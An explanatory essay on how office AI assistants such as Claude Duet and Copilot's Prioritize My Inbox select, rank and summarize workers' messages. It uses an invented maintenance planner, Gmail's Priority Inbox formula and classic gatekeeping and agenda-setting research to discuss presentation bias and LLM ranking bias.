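# AI assistants as agenda setters at work: how they shape what employees pay attention to

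## How an AI assistant comes between workers and their messages

An office AI assistant is software built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A worker or an employer gives it access to mail, chats, calendar and files, and it reports on them or acts on them. It may sort the inbox, write up a meeting, or send a short list each morning of what matters now.

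Workers can still open the inbox and read everything, but those with time to do so would hardly need the assistant. The software therefore influences which matters they notice first and which they never see. Newspaper editors have long had similar influence over the public, and media researchers have spent decades measuring it. But thousands of people read the same front page and can compare it with a rival's, while an assistant's brief has one reader, who can check it only by reading the messages they hoped to skip.

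### How much there is to read

The figures usually cited for message volume come from Microsoft, which counted traffic in its own office software up to February 15, 2025. The average worker received 117 emails a day and 153 messages per weekday in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. People skimmed most of the emails in under a minute. Emails with 20 or more recipients had grown by 7% in a year, while one-to-one threads had shrunk by 5%. Of the people online at 6 a.m., 40% were going through their email to find the day's priorities, a task that a morning brief takes over.

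The figures of 117 and 153 messages a day may lean towards busy people. Microsoft also reported 275 interruptions a day, or one every two minutes, but its notes on method show that this describes only the busiest 20% of users, ranked by how many emails, chats and meeting invitations they receive. The notes give no sample for the 117 and the 153, which add up to 270, close to the heavy users' 275. The data also exclude schools and customers in the European Union, and Microsoft sells the AI that it recommends as the solution. Still, half of those 270 messages, at a minute each, would take more than two hours a day.

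Dana, an invented worker who will serve as the example from here on, plans maintenance at an industrial plant. She decides which equipment comes out of service, when, and which crew works on it. She gets 120 messages a day, well under Microsoft's average, and her assistant's brief shows her five. The other 115 include a note from a technician about a valve that keeps developing the same fault. The note is still in her inbox, but it goes unread while she deals with the five.

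### What happens to a message

Between the technician pressing "send" and Dana reading her brief, the assistant takes five steps.

1. It collects. The assistant fetches messages from the accounts that someone has connected to it. A phone call, a paper logbook or a chat channel that nobody connected cannot turn up in the brief, however important it is.
2. It selects. Some messages go forward and the rest do not. This step takes Dana from 120 messages to five.
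3. It ranks. The assistant puts the chosen items in order, or sorts all the mail into classes such as high, normal and low.
4. It summarizes. The LLM rewrites a message or a whole thread as a line or two, and Dana reads the original only if she clicks through.
5. It alerts. Later in the day, the assistant interrupts her for some new messages and stays silent about others.

Selecting, ranking, summarizing and alerting together make up curation. Collecting supplies what they work on.

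Before LLMs, people wrote rules that moved newsletters to a folder, and Gmail's Priority Inbox ranked mail by predicted importance. An LLM can work from the meaning of the text, so if a worker says that customer complaints matter, it can flag an angry message that never uses the word "complaint". It can also select, rank and summarize in one step, as when it reduces 120 messages to five lines, and there may be no list of scores for anyone to inspect.

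An assistant's checking schedule can also delay messages. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, reported that Claude Duet, Anthropic's new assistant, checks connected accounts every few hours. Continual checking would use up a subscriber's quota much faster. If the technician writes at ten past nine, just after a check, Dana may not hear about it until the afternoon, even if the assistant rates the note as urgent.

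### The products in December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three companies launched assistants that work in the background and come to the user unprompted. Meta released Muse on September 8, OpenAI released Dots on September 29, and Anthropic opened a preview of Duet on October 21. *What Claude Duet needs to know to judge what's urgent* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Dots bring work "sometimes before you even think to ask." Google has added a similar feature, AI Inbox, to the Workspace version of Gmail, and Microsoft has added a "Today" briefing to Copilot.

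Muse has the largest reported user base of the three newcomers. According to Shao, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on an October 21 earnings call that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users, but the figure does not separate people who use Muse for work from those who use it for shopping.

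According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the company built Duet for professionals and small business owners with more to do than they can track. Duet sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps. It then watches those apps and sends a message only when something needs the user's attention. Anthropic names judgment as the product's main strength and designed Duet to "decide what needs you, what can wait". It presents this selecting and alerting as the reason to use the product.

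Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the product page, carries a sample brief for a small café company, and it happens to have five items:

- a job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 p.m.
- a customer who wants new terms on a $410,000 renewal
- a health permit that needs an approval and $640
- an investor meeting on Thursday at 10
- 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, 19 of them from one location

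A sample on a marketing page doesn't show how Duet behaves with real mail, but it suggests what Anthropic thinks a good brief contains. Four of the five items have a date or a sum of money attached, and Dana's valve note has neither. The technician is not waiting for an answer, no offer expires tonight, and the cost will become clear only when the valve fails. The item about the delivery orders was included because of a pattern. No single wrong order would deserve a place in a founder's morning brief, so someone or something had to notice that there were 27 and that most came from the same place. But an assistant that did this with fault reports could put Dana's valve at the top of the list, and she might never have spotted the pattern herself.

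To do that, it would need the other fault reports, some of which may have gone to other people. Reynar argues that in companies generally, what counts as urgent depends on facts spread across everybody's email. Reynar has an interest in the argument, since the post is on the blog of this+that, a firm that sells a shared store of company knowledge. But the argument still applies to Dana. If the last two notes about the valve went to the night supervisor, an assistant that reads only Dana's mail would find one minor fault.

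Anthropic has said that Duet is an "early version" and "still might misread a thread or miscalibrate what's urgent," according to a passage from The Verge reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026). The passage also describes a safeguard in which Duet asks the user for approval before a big step such as sending a payment or deleting something. This can't cover omissions, because the assistant would have to mention the valve note to ask Dana whether it could leave it out. According to its product page, Duet "goes quiet until something needs you", so she will probably take a quiet afternoon to mean that nothing important came in.

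For now, Duet reaches people at work mostly through their own subscriptions. The preview has a waitlist and covers Pro and Max plans in the US, but not yet Team and Enterprise plans. Companies can give Anthropic's models access to their messages in other ways. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that since July 7, 2026, Claude can draft, send and organize mail in Microsoft 365 if an administrator enables this, although it can only read Teams. In November, Anthropic began a beta test of Claude Meetings on its Team and Enterprise plans. It joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant and takes notes, so an assistant can also collect and summarize what people say.

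### The short life of Prioritize My Inbox

Microsoft is withdrawing Prioritize My Inbox, a feature that let its AI assistant, Copilot, prioritize email in the mail program Outlook. Microsoft's help page, *Prioritize my inbox*, describes the feature in unusual detail. According to the page, Copilot gave each email high, normal or low priority on arrival, based on factors including the people on the thread, their job titles and the content of the message. It favoured mail that required the reader to act. High-priority mail got an up arrow. A short summary replaced the first line of the email in the message list, and when the reader opened a message, a few lines explained why Copilot had rated it as important.

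Users had partial control over what Copilot prioritized. To start the feature, they had to supply at least one instruction, such as "It's from my manager" or "It's about a customer complaint". Mark Stratford, a Microsoft product manager, told readers of the company's account of its internal rollout, "You choose what is important." But Copilot also came with a starting set of rules, took job titles into account whether or not a user had mentioned them, and learned from each user's past behavior. Microsoft's help page lists factors without weights, so how much a job title counted is unknown. A planner whose only instruction was "It's from my manager" would have had a tool well suited to catching the manager's mail but not a technician's.

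Copilot did not assess mail that a rule had sent to a subfolder, mail that the sender had marked as low importance, meeting invitations, encrypted messages that it could not read, or mail with very little content. The last exclusion matters for Dana because people on a plant floor write short notes, such as "valve stuck again."

Microsoft counted more than 2,000 customer organizations, with 3.7 million email accounts, that could use the feature, and it also made the feature available to all 220,000 of its own employees. Each user had to turn it on, and the figures don't include how many did.

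Microsoft then began removing its email prioritization features, starting with phones. In late June 2025, it had begun adding a priority view to Outlook's mobile apps, with separate groups for high-priority mail and mail that needed a reply, and it planned to finish by late December. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Outlook for iOS/Android*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers, includes a February 4, 2026 update stating that Microsoft had removed the view "in response to user feedback and costs". Windows Central's *Once called an email revolution by Microsoft, this Outlook feature* reported that Microsoft would start retiring Prioritize My Inbox on October 26, 2026, and finish by the end of March 2027, so some users may still have it in December 2026. Microsoft described this as part of a cleanup to make Outlook simpler and gave little other explanation.

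Microsoft has published nothing on how often Copilot got a priority right, so the retirement doesn't prove that the sorting was bad. The mention of costs is more informative, because running an LLM over every email that millions of people receive is expensive. The same pressure is why Duet checks only every few hours. What workers see therefore depends partly on how much computing the vendor will pay for.

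Prioritize My Inbox added arrows to messages but left them all in the inbox, unlike the tools that are replacing it. Unless Dana filtered her mail, the valve note would still have been in the list, unmarked, and she might have seen it while scrolling. The newer tools give her a brief, a separate page of five items that doesn't include the note.

### Three terms from media research

Three concepts from research on news describe how an assistant comes between workers and their messages. Gatekeeping is deciding which items pass through a channel, and an assistant does this when it collects and selects messages. Agenda-setting is the effect by which topics that a source makes prominent come to seem more important to its audience, and an assistant can have this effect when it ranks messages and sends alerts. Framing is stressing some features of a matter over others, which shapes how people understand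 it, and an assistant can do this when it summarizes.

The terms don't match the steps exactly. An item that makes the brief at all is already prominent, even in fifth place, so selecting feeds agenda-setting too. But the terms do separate three things that can go wrong for Dana. The valve note may never reach her. It may reach her at the bottom of a list whose top four items have already persuaded her that the week is about contracts and staffing. Or it may be worded in a way that changes how she understands it. "Valve stuck, technician freed it" and "valve stuck again" would both be accurate, but she would take the first for a finished job and the second for one she has to plan.

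## Gatekeeping and the choice of what gets through

The valve note can fail to reach Dana for several reasons, and only some of them are gatekeeping. Gatekeeping is the choice of which items pass through a channel, and it is unavoidable when more items arrive than the channel can carry. A five-line brief has to leave out most of Dana's messages, including many that deserve an answer.

A spam filter has an easier job than a gatekeeper because it removes mail that almost every recipient would reject, so one filter can serve millions of people. Access control determines who may open a mailbox or a file, however important the contents are. Dana's assistant can't read the night supervisor's mail because Dana has no permission to read it. Censors suppress material because they or their employers object to it, and they would do so even if there were room for it. A gatekeeper leaves out messages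 that Dana is allowed to read and that nobody objects to, because other messages seem more important. In practice, censorship and gatekeeping can be hard to tell apart, since someone who dislikes a message can always claim there was no room for it.

### Food, news and a company board

During the Second World War, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin came to the idea of gatekeeping while studying how to change what American families ate. He traced food through channels from the shop or garden to the table, and found that at certain points, or gates, someone, usually the housewife, decided whether it went any further. In his last article, he pointed out that news items travel through similar channels. Lewin thought that either impartial rules or gatekeepers control a gate, and that a researcher should begin by finding out who the gatekeepers are.

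Office assistants both apply fixed rules and act as gatekeepers. Copilot skipped encrypted mail and meeting invitations by rule, but it acted as a gatekeeper when it rated a message as high or low priority based on its content.

In *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964), the journalism researcher David Manning White applied Lewin's idea to a newspaper. He studied a wire editor, whom he called Mr. Gates, who chose the national and international stories for a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. For one week in February 1949, Mr. Gates saved every story he rejected. After finishing his pages each night, he spent up to two hours writing a reason on each rejected story, if he could remember one. The news agencies sent him about 12,400 column inches that week, and he printed 1,297, about a tenth.

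White concluded that the choice of news was "highly subjective", and some of the notes support this. Mr. Gates rejected one story with "He's too Red" and marked another, about a pension scheme he thought dubious, "Never use this." But 640 of the 1,333 reasons in White's table were practical ones, some version of "no space" or "too late". The proportion rose through the evening as the pages filled up, so a story good enough for the front page at eight o'clock might be rejected at eleven.

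Mr. Gates sometimes cited lack of space when he rejected a story he disliked. One evening, three agencies sent him the same statement by a cardinal who had criticized their reporting. He rejected it three times, once with the note "No space-pure propaganda."

The agencies had also determined much of the mix of stories before Mr. Gates saw it. Disasters made up 3.4% of both the copy he received and the copy he printed, while national politics made up 14.5% of what he received and 15.8% of what he printed. The main exception was human interest, which fell from 35% to 23%. When Walter Gieber studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956, he found that they were "passive" and did not examine the incoming news in a truly critical way. Gieber's finding fits White's figures better than White's conclusion does. It also suggests that much of what Dana's assistant shows her will depend on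 who writes to her, and how often.

White could study Mr. Gates's choices only because Mr. Gates kept the stories he rejected and gave his reasons. Copilot explained why it had rated a message as important, but that explanation doesn't show why it passed over other messages.

Mr. Gates had little to gain from any one story, but gatekeepers inside companies can have a stake in what gets through. In 1972 the organizational researcher Andrew Pettigrew published a study of a manager who filtered what a company's board heard. *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (Pettigrew, 1975) followed four decisions to buy computers at a large organization in England between 1957 and 1968. Several suppliers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million, but some had better access than others to the people with power. Pettigrew concluded that gatekeepers could shape the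 outcome to suit their own position in the firm's politics.

A gatekeeper like this can leave the formal decision to the board, which chooses freely among the options it has heard about and has no particular reason to ask about the rest. An assistant with no career to protect would have the same effect on Dana if it left out the same sort of message every day.

### How Gmail's Priority Inbox scored a message

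Priority Inbox, which Google added to Gmail in 2010, is old technology, but it is a useful example of automated gatekeeping because its engineers published the formula. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explains that importance is harder to predict than spam because users disagree about what is important, so the engineers needed a separate model for each of millions of people. To avoid asking users to label their mail, they counted an email as important if the user acted on it within a certain time, for example by opening it or replying.

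The system described each email with several hundred features, which fell into four groups:

- social features, such as the share of this sender's mail that the recipient reads
- content features, such as a word in the subject line that has recently gone with the recipient acting on mail
- thread features, such as whether the recipient started the conversation
- label features, based on the labels that the user's own filters apply

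It then multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results, once with global weights learned from everybody's mail and once with personal weights. The personal weights recorded only how the user differed from the average, so a new user could start with the global model. The sum of the two scores, s, gave the probability p that the user would act on the message:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and negative scores give less. Suppose the technician's note gets a global score of −0.4. With that score alone, p would be 0.40, so the average user would be slightly more likely to ignore the note than to open it. But Dana has opened few of this technician's notes, and her personal score is −0.9. The two scores add up to −1.3, so p = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) = 1 / 4.67, or about 0.21.

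Priority Inbox decided whether to mark a message as important by comparing its probability score with a cut-off. The cut-off differed from user to user because people varied widely in how much mail they wanted marked. The system couldn't infer this preference from their behavior, since many people open mail that is interesting but not important, so it needed their corrections. If someone kept correcting it in the same direction, it moved their cut-off immediately.

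Aberdeen and colleagues tested the system on 160,000 emails that users had marked by hand. The global model alone got 45% of them wrong. Adding the personal weights cut this to 38%, and adding personal cut-offs cut it to 31%, so adjusting for how much mail a person wanted flagged reduced errors as much as adjusting for which kinds. These error rates are high partly because people mostly mark an email when the system has got it wrong, so the sample contains many hard cases.

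Judged by users' behavior on ordinary mail, the system was right about 80% of the time, give or take five points. Its rate of false negatives (important mail that it failed to mark) was three to four times its rate of false positives. The engineers do not specify whether both rates are shares of all mail. If they are, Dana could expect 24 errors in 120 messages, and 18 or 19 of those would be unmarked messages that she went on to act on.

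The engineers defended the imbalance by arguing that people read plenty of mail they would admit is unimportant, so many of these false negatives were correct from the user's point of view. That is plausible, but the definition can also hide errors. If Dana sees the valve note in the list and doesn't open it, the system counts its low score as a correct prediction. The 80% therefore includes no penalty for messages that she ignored but should have read.

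### How a low score can keep itself low

After each email, Priority Inbox compared its prediction with what the user did. If Dana opened the valve note, the error was 1 − p, or 0.79, and the system raised the weights of the note's features. If she had the chance to see it and did nothing, the error was −p, or −0.21, and the system lowered those weights. It used passive-aggressive updating, which ignores errors below a set size and corrects larger ones more strongly. Manual corrections counted for more than ordinary clicks.

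Learning of this kind is prone to presentation bias, the distortion that arises when a system learns from behavior its own display has influenced. Priority Inbox displayed the mail it rated as important more prominently, which made people more likely to open it and so raised the measured accuracy of its predictions. Aberdeen and colleagues found that accuracy was two or three points higher for active users of the feature than for a control group, and attributed the difference to presentation bias.

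An average effect of two or three points can hide a much larger effect on one sender. Suppose Dana notices every note in the important group at the top of the screen but only one in five of those further down, and opens half of the technician's notes that she notices. She will then open 50% of the technician's notes if the system puts them at the top and 10% if it puts them below. Call this opening rate q and the system's prediction of it p. The average error is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p, so if we leave aside the errors that the system ignores, its prediction drifts towards q.

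With a cut-off of 0.3, the valve note goes below because its score starts at 0.21. Dana opens 10% of such notes there, so the prediction falls towards 0.10. If the score had started at 0.35, the note would have gone to the top, she would have opened half of such notes, and the prediction would have risen towards 0.50. Dana and the notes are the same in both cases, but the starting score determines which way the prediction moves, and either way the later predictions look accurate.

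Google's engineers partly corrected for this. Their system learned only from mail that the user had had an opportunity to see, based on when they were last active in Gmail. If Dana was on holiday for a fortnight, the notes left unopened during that time would not count against the technician. But if she was at her desk and never scrolled down far enough to see a note, it counted as seen and ignored. The rule corrects for her absence but not for the note's low exposure, meaning its small chance of being seen in that position.

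A fuller correction would account for how often Dana notices a message. If she notices one in five of the lower messages, the system could divide her 10% opening rate by 0.2 to recover the true 50%. But to estimate that one-in-five figure, it would have to move some messages up or down at random and record how she responded, and people who rely on the ordering may object.

The system also ignored any action taken more than a certain number of days after delivery, because storing features for longer cost too much. A planner may well wait three weeks to act on a fault report, until the next shutdown, and the system would learn nothing from that action.

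A morning brief makes the problem harder. An item left out of the brief gets no exposure there, so an assistant that learns from Dana's clicks on the brief gets no evidence about whether she cares about it. A rule like Google's would stop the assistant from concluding that she doesn't care about valves, but the assistant still couldn't learn that it was wrong to leave out the note unless she found it herself and complained.

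### Gates that read the message

An LLM that works from the text of a message needs no history of clicks, so it can assess a first email from a stranger. It can also take account of the word "again" in "valve stuck again" even if that word has never predicted anything about Dana. The loop in the previous example would not arise, at least until the vendor also fed the assistant her past behavior, as Microsoft did with Copilot. But there are no published weights to examine, so researchers have to give the model choices and see what it selects.

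In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) tested three large commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two small enough to run on a laptop (Google's Gemma 3n E2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers told each model to act as a professor who had received requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

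In a pilot, each model got one request at a time and approved them all, regardless of the requester's country. The researchers then had the models choose which of two people should get a scarce resource. The two were identical except that one came from the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and the other from the Global South. The team tested every pairing of 32 northern and 80 southern countries, in both listing orders, with three resources and four levels of academic seniority. This came to 307,200 prompts across the five models.

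The models now had clear preferences, but in opposite directions. The table gives the median share of choices that went to the requester from the Global South.

| Model | Southern requester listed second | Southern requester listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% |

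The large models' preference depended mostly on income. When both countries were equally rich, Claude showed almost no preference, Gemini still slightly preferred the southern requester, and GPT-4o preferred the northern one. The small models preferred the northern requester regardless of income. AlDahoul and colleagues could not tell whether size, safety training or training data explained this difference, because the small models differed from the large ones in all three.

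The order of the list affected every model's choice. Being listed first multiplied a southern requester's odds by 4.5 on average, which would raise an even chance to about 82%. In a second experiment, the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor. They rarely picked the undergraduate, who was first on the list in 353 of the 355 cases where they did. Most of the models favored the PhD candidate, though Claude usually gave the CV to the tenured professor.

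The models also wrote a short justification for each choice, but the required format put the decision first. The researchers therefore treated the justifications as stated reasons, without assuming that they described how the models had decided. The same caution applies when an office assistant explains in a few lines why a message is important. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that selecting by nationality would be discriminatory, but it made that kind of choice in the great majority of prompts.

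These results may not carry over to a real inbox. The two requests differed only in nationality, whereas real messages differ in content, and the researchers did not test whether the preferences persist when the model has better grounds for choosing. They also used only one prompt wording for each resource, and only in English. Still, the contrast with the pilot matters for the design of a brief. An assistant that rates messages one at a time can call all of them important, so a tester who gives it single messages may find no bias. If it has only five places to fill, it must choose between senders, and any bias it has can show. The bias may also have been present in the pilot, where requests came singly, because a yes-or-no answer that is always yes can't reveal a slight reluctance.

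*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that filters news for journalists, which is closer to judging what matters in a person's work than choosing between professors' correspondents is. The system read trade articles about AI in newsrooms, extracted each use of AI, and rated its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The prompt listed timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience as the criteria.

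The best of five OpenAI models, o3, found 72 of the 75 uses that the researchers had identified and wrongly flagged seven others. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its finds that were right) and recall (the share of the researchers' uses that it found), was 0.94 out of 1.

Rating them was harder. The models' scores exactly matched the average of three human raters in only 14% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, but came within one point in 72% to 92%. The human raters also agreed little with each other. Pairs of raters scored between 0.03 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Because the experts agreed so little, there is no firm standard for judging the models' ratings wrong.

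The researchers then ran the system on live articles for a week. It extracted 274 items, and one of the researchers, a reporter who covers this subject, checked a random sample of 20. The reporter agreed with half of the system's ratings of 4 or higher, and the system caught half of the items that the reporter rated 4 or higher. These figures are only rough, because the sample is tiny and the reporter helped to build the system. Still, the system found three strong leads that were new to the reporter.

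Hagar and colleagues found that the system overrated vague descriptions that sounded technically novel and underrated plain accounts of tools that were already making a difference. An assistant sorting a plant's inbox could make a similar mistake by ranking an email about a pilot of predictive-maintenance software above one that reads "valve stuck again."

Four of the 20 items were also duplicates, because the system read each article separately and could not detect repeated stories. An assistant that reads Dana's messages one by one would have the same difficulty with a recurring fault. Putting all 120 messages into one prompt would help, but AlDahoul and colleagues found that an item's position on the list affected the result in this sort of comparison. A vendor could run each comparison twice with the order reversed and average the answers, which would take about twice as much computation.

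### Whether the open inbox makes a difference

One objection is that these assistants are not gatekeepers because they block nothing. Dana can still open her inbox, whereas readers of Mr. Gates's newspaper could not see the stories he rejected.

The objection is right about the difference. But before Dana had an assistant, she skimmed 120 messages a day and missed some, so a fair test compares the brief with her skimming, and the assistant might well do better.

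But how much the open inbox helps depends on how often Dana looks at it. Google's engineers reported that people with Priority Inbox spent less time on unimportant mail and were more confident about archiving or deleting email in bulk. Once Dana archives a batch unread, only someone who thinks to search for the valve note can find it. Agents that can organize mail themselves, as Claude now can in Microsoft 365, could move the note out of the inbox without her.

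Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dana notices half of the messages that matter when she skims her inbox. With a brief, she skims the full inbox only one day in five, so she finds 10% of the important messages the brief leaves out. If the brief catches a share r of the messages that matter, she sees r + 0.1(1 − r) of them, which is more than half only if r is above about 0.44. With the newsroom system's recall of 0.50, she would see 55%, slightly more than by skimming every day.

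But an average can hide large differences between kinds of message. A brief might catch 90% of the emails about contracts and 20% of the fault reports from technicians. Dana would see 91% of the contract emails but only 28% of the fault reports, down from half. She would think the brief was working well, because it caught most of the messages she knows about.

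## Agenda-setting and what feed experiments show about it

Suppose the valve note does get into Dana's brief, but in fifth place, below two items about customer complaints, an item about next year's budget and an item about a vacancy. If her brief ranks the valve this low every morning, she may come to see it as a minor problem.

This is agenda-setting, which media researchers describe as a transfer of salience, or prominence, from a source to its audience. Anyone can measure a topic's salience in a brief by noting how often it appears and how near the top. Measuring its salience for Dana requires asking her which problems matter most or watching what she works on first.

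Persuasion differs from agenda-setting because it changes people's opinions on a topic. An engineer who convinces Dana to replace the valve instead of repairing it again has persuaded her. A brief that listed the valve first for two weeks without mentioning replacement could leave her undecided about replacing it but still thinking about valves every Monday. The political scientist Bernard Cohen drew this distinction in 1963, writing that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about.

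A brief can also match Dana's priorities without having influenced them. The assistant may have learned them from her instructions and clicks, or Dana and the assistant may both be following her manager's emails. The brief sets her agenda only if she would have ranked her priorities differently without it. That is hard to establish, because nobody can observe Dana with and without the brief in the same month.

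### Voters in Chapel Hill

In the founding study of agenda-setting, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most during the 1968 US presidential campaign, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention the news media serving those voters gave to each issue. The correlation between the media's main emphasis and the voters' judgments was 0.967, where 1 would be perfect agreement. McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 and called the effect agenda-setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how researchers later extended the idea from topics to the features of a topic that a source stresses, which brings it close to framing.

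The correlation is very high, but it comes from one community at one time. It also compares the media with the voters as a group. If 40 voters name foreign policy as their main concern, 30 name crime and 20 name taxes, the group has a ranking even though each voter gave only one answer. A match at the group level does not show that any one person's priorities follow the news, which is what matters for a brief with only one reader.

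Many researchers repeated the study, with confusing results. According to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982), they still disagreed in the early 1980s about whether anyone had demonstrated an effect, and about whether editors were shaping the public's concerns or covering what the public already cared about.

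### Scoring Dana's brief

The same comparison works for a brief, because it needs only two rankings of the same issues. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of issues, d is the gap between an issue's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared gaps.

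Suppose the brief keeps the same order of emphasis for a month, and Dana ranks the five issues at the start and again at the end.

| Issue | Rank in the brief | Dana's rank at first | Dana's rank a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Budget | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hiring | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 5 | 1 | 2 |

At first, Dana's ranking and the brief's differ by two places on four issues and by four places on maintenance. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. A month later they add up to 0 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Dana's order was roughly the reverse of the brief's and now loosely resembles it.

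The brief's influence is one of several possible explanations, and chance is another. Five issues can be ordered in 120 ways, and 41 of those have a correlation of 0.3 or higher with the brief's order, so a random order would match the brief at least this well about a third of the time. Dana's later ranking is also still closer to her own earlier one, with a correlation of 0.5, than to the brief.

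Events could also explain the change. If a bad batch went out in the second week, complaints may have risen to the top of Dana's list because customers were ringing her. Or her manager may have told her that complaints came first. The assistant could have picked up that priority from the manager's emails weeks before Dana did, in which case the brief put complaints first before she did but didn't influence her. The brief's order stayed the same all month, so we can at least rule out that the assistant was adjusting to Dana in that time.

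To isolate the brief's influence, a researcher would need to randomly assign different briefs to planners who face the same events. The views of comparable planners who got a different brief would then indicate what Dana would have thought without hers. Iyengar and colleagues took this approach with television.

### Splicing stories into the evening news

Iyengar and colleagues paid residents of the New Haven area $20 each to come to converted offices at Yale on six consecutive days. On the first day, the participants rated eight national problems on importance, the need for government action, their own concern and how often they talked about them. The four ratings together gave each problem a score from 4 to 20. For the next four days, the participants watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted old ones. A day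 after the last broadcast, the participants rated the problems again.

In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories, totaling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in US defense, and 15 people saw none of them. The first group ranked defense sixth of the eight problems before seeing the stories and second afterwards. Its rank did not change in the other group. In the second experiment, three groups of 14 or 15 people saw repeated stories on defense, pollution or inflation. Defense rose from sixth to fourth in the group that saw defense stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second in the group that saw pollution stories.

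Inflation got the most coverage, at 21 minutes, but the coverage had no effect. Participants had started with an average score of 18.5 out of 20 for inflation, so there was little room for it to rise. The same could happen at work. If Dana's plant has just had a serious accident, a brief full of safety items can hardly make safety more important to her.

The researchers put the inserted stories in the middle of the broadcast, so the effect came from repetition and not from a place at the top. The fifth line of the brief may therefore make the valve seem much more important to Dana if valve faults keep appearing in it. The researchers also removed stories about the other test problems from each group's broadcasts, so the experiments can't separate the influence of what viewers saw from that of what was missing.

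Iyengar and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. They expected people who remembered more of the stories to change their priorities more, but the correlations were weak, slightly negative (−0.13 in the first experiment and −0.20 in the second) and not statistically significant. They also counted the objections in the thoughts participants listed about each story, such as a complaint that a report on toxic waste was overdone. The more objections people had, the less their concern rose, with a correlation of −0.40. People who knew more about politics objected more.

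The coverage also changed how people judged the president, an effect the researchers call priming. Among participants who had seen defense stories in the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter on defense correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88, compared with 0.53 among the others. The first experiment's results were less consistent, and the pattern reversed for Carter's competence. If priming works the same way at the plant, a month of complaints at the top of the brief could lead Dana to judge a crew leader mostly on complaints, even if no item mentioned that crew leader.

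These experiments had only 72 participants in total. The researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, who sometimes chatted, so the participants weren't fully independent of each other. In the first experiment, some people dropped out early and the researchers had to merge sessions, which confounded the treatment with the time of day. Participants filled out the final questionnaire only 24 hours after the last broadcast, so the experiments didn't measure lasting effects. That is less of a problem for a daily brief, because another one arrives the next morning.

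### Coin flips at 48 news outlets

An agenda-setting experiment outside the laboratory requires randomizing what journalists publish, which journalists refuse to allow. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, reached a compromise after three years of negotiation. The researchers chose the policy area, approved the subject and randomly assigned the week of publication, while journalists at 48 mostly small outlets wrote the articles.

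For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or jobs, and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject. A coin flip decided which week the articles came out, and the other week was the control. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, the outlets published 10.66 articles in the policy area in a treatment week and 7.72 in a control week, so each experiment tested the effect of about three extra articles.

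King and colleagues report that those articles increased discussion of the broad policy area on Twitter by 62.7%, or 13,166 posts. That percentage compares the extra posts from a whole week with the volume of a single day. Spread over the six days the researchers tracked, the increase is about 10% a day, which is still a lot for three articles. However, the researchers kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. They used simulations to check how often this rule would produce a false positive, but that is a separate problem from exaggeration.

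King and colleagues also found that, by the end of the week, the balance of opinion in the posts had moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. Both supporters and opponents had posted more. The shift in balance was significant only when the researchers pooled five or six days, and it need not mean that anyone changed their mind, since different people may have joined in. The articles had a much clearer effect on how many people were talking about immigration than on which side they took, as Cohen would have expected.

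Later work suggests that news has little short-term effect on opinions. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with the German news site Focus Online, each with more than 3,000 participants, and compared readers of true and fabricated stories. The stories had large effects on readers' factual beliefs but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences. The experiments varied the accuracy of the news but not its prominence, so they tested learning and persuasion but not agenda-setting.

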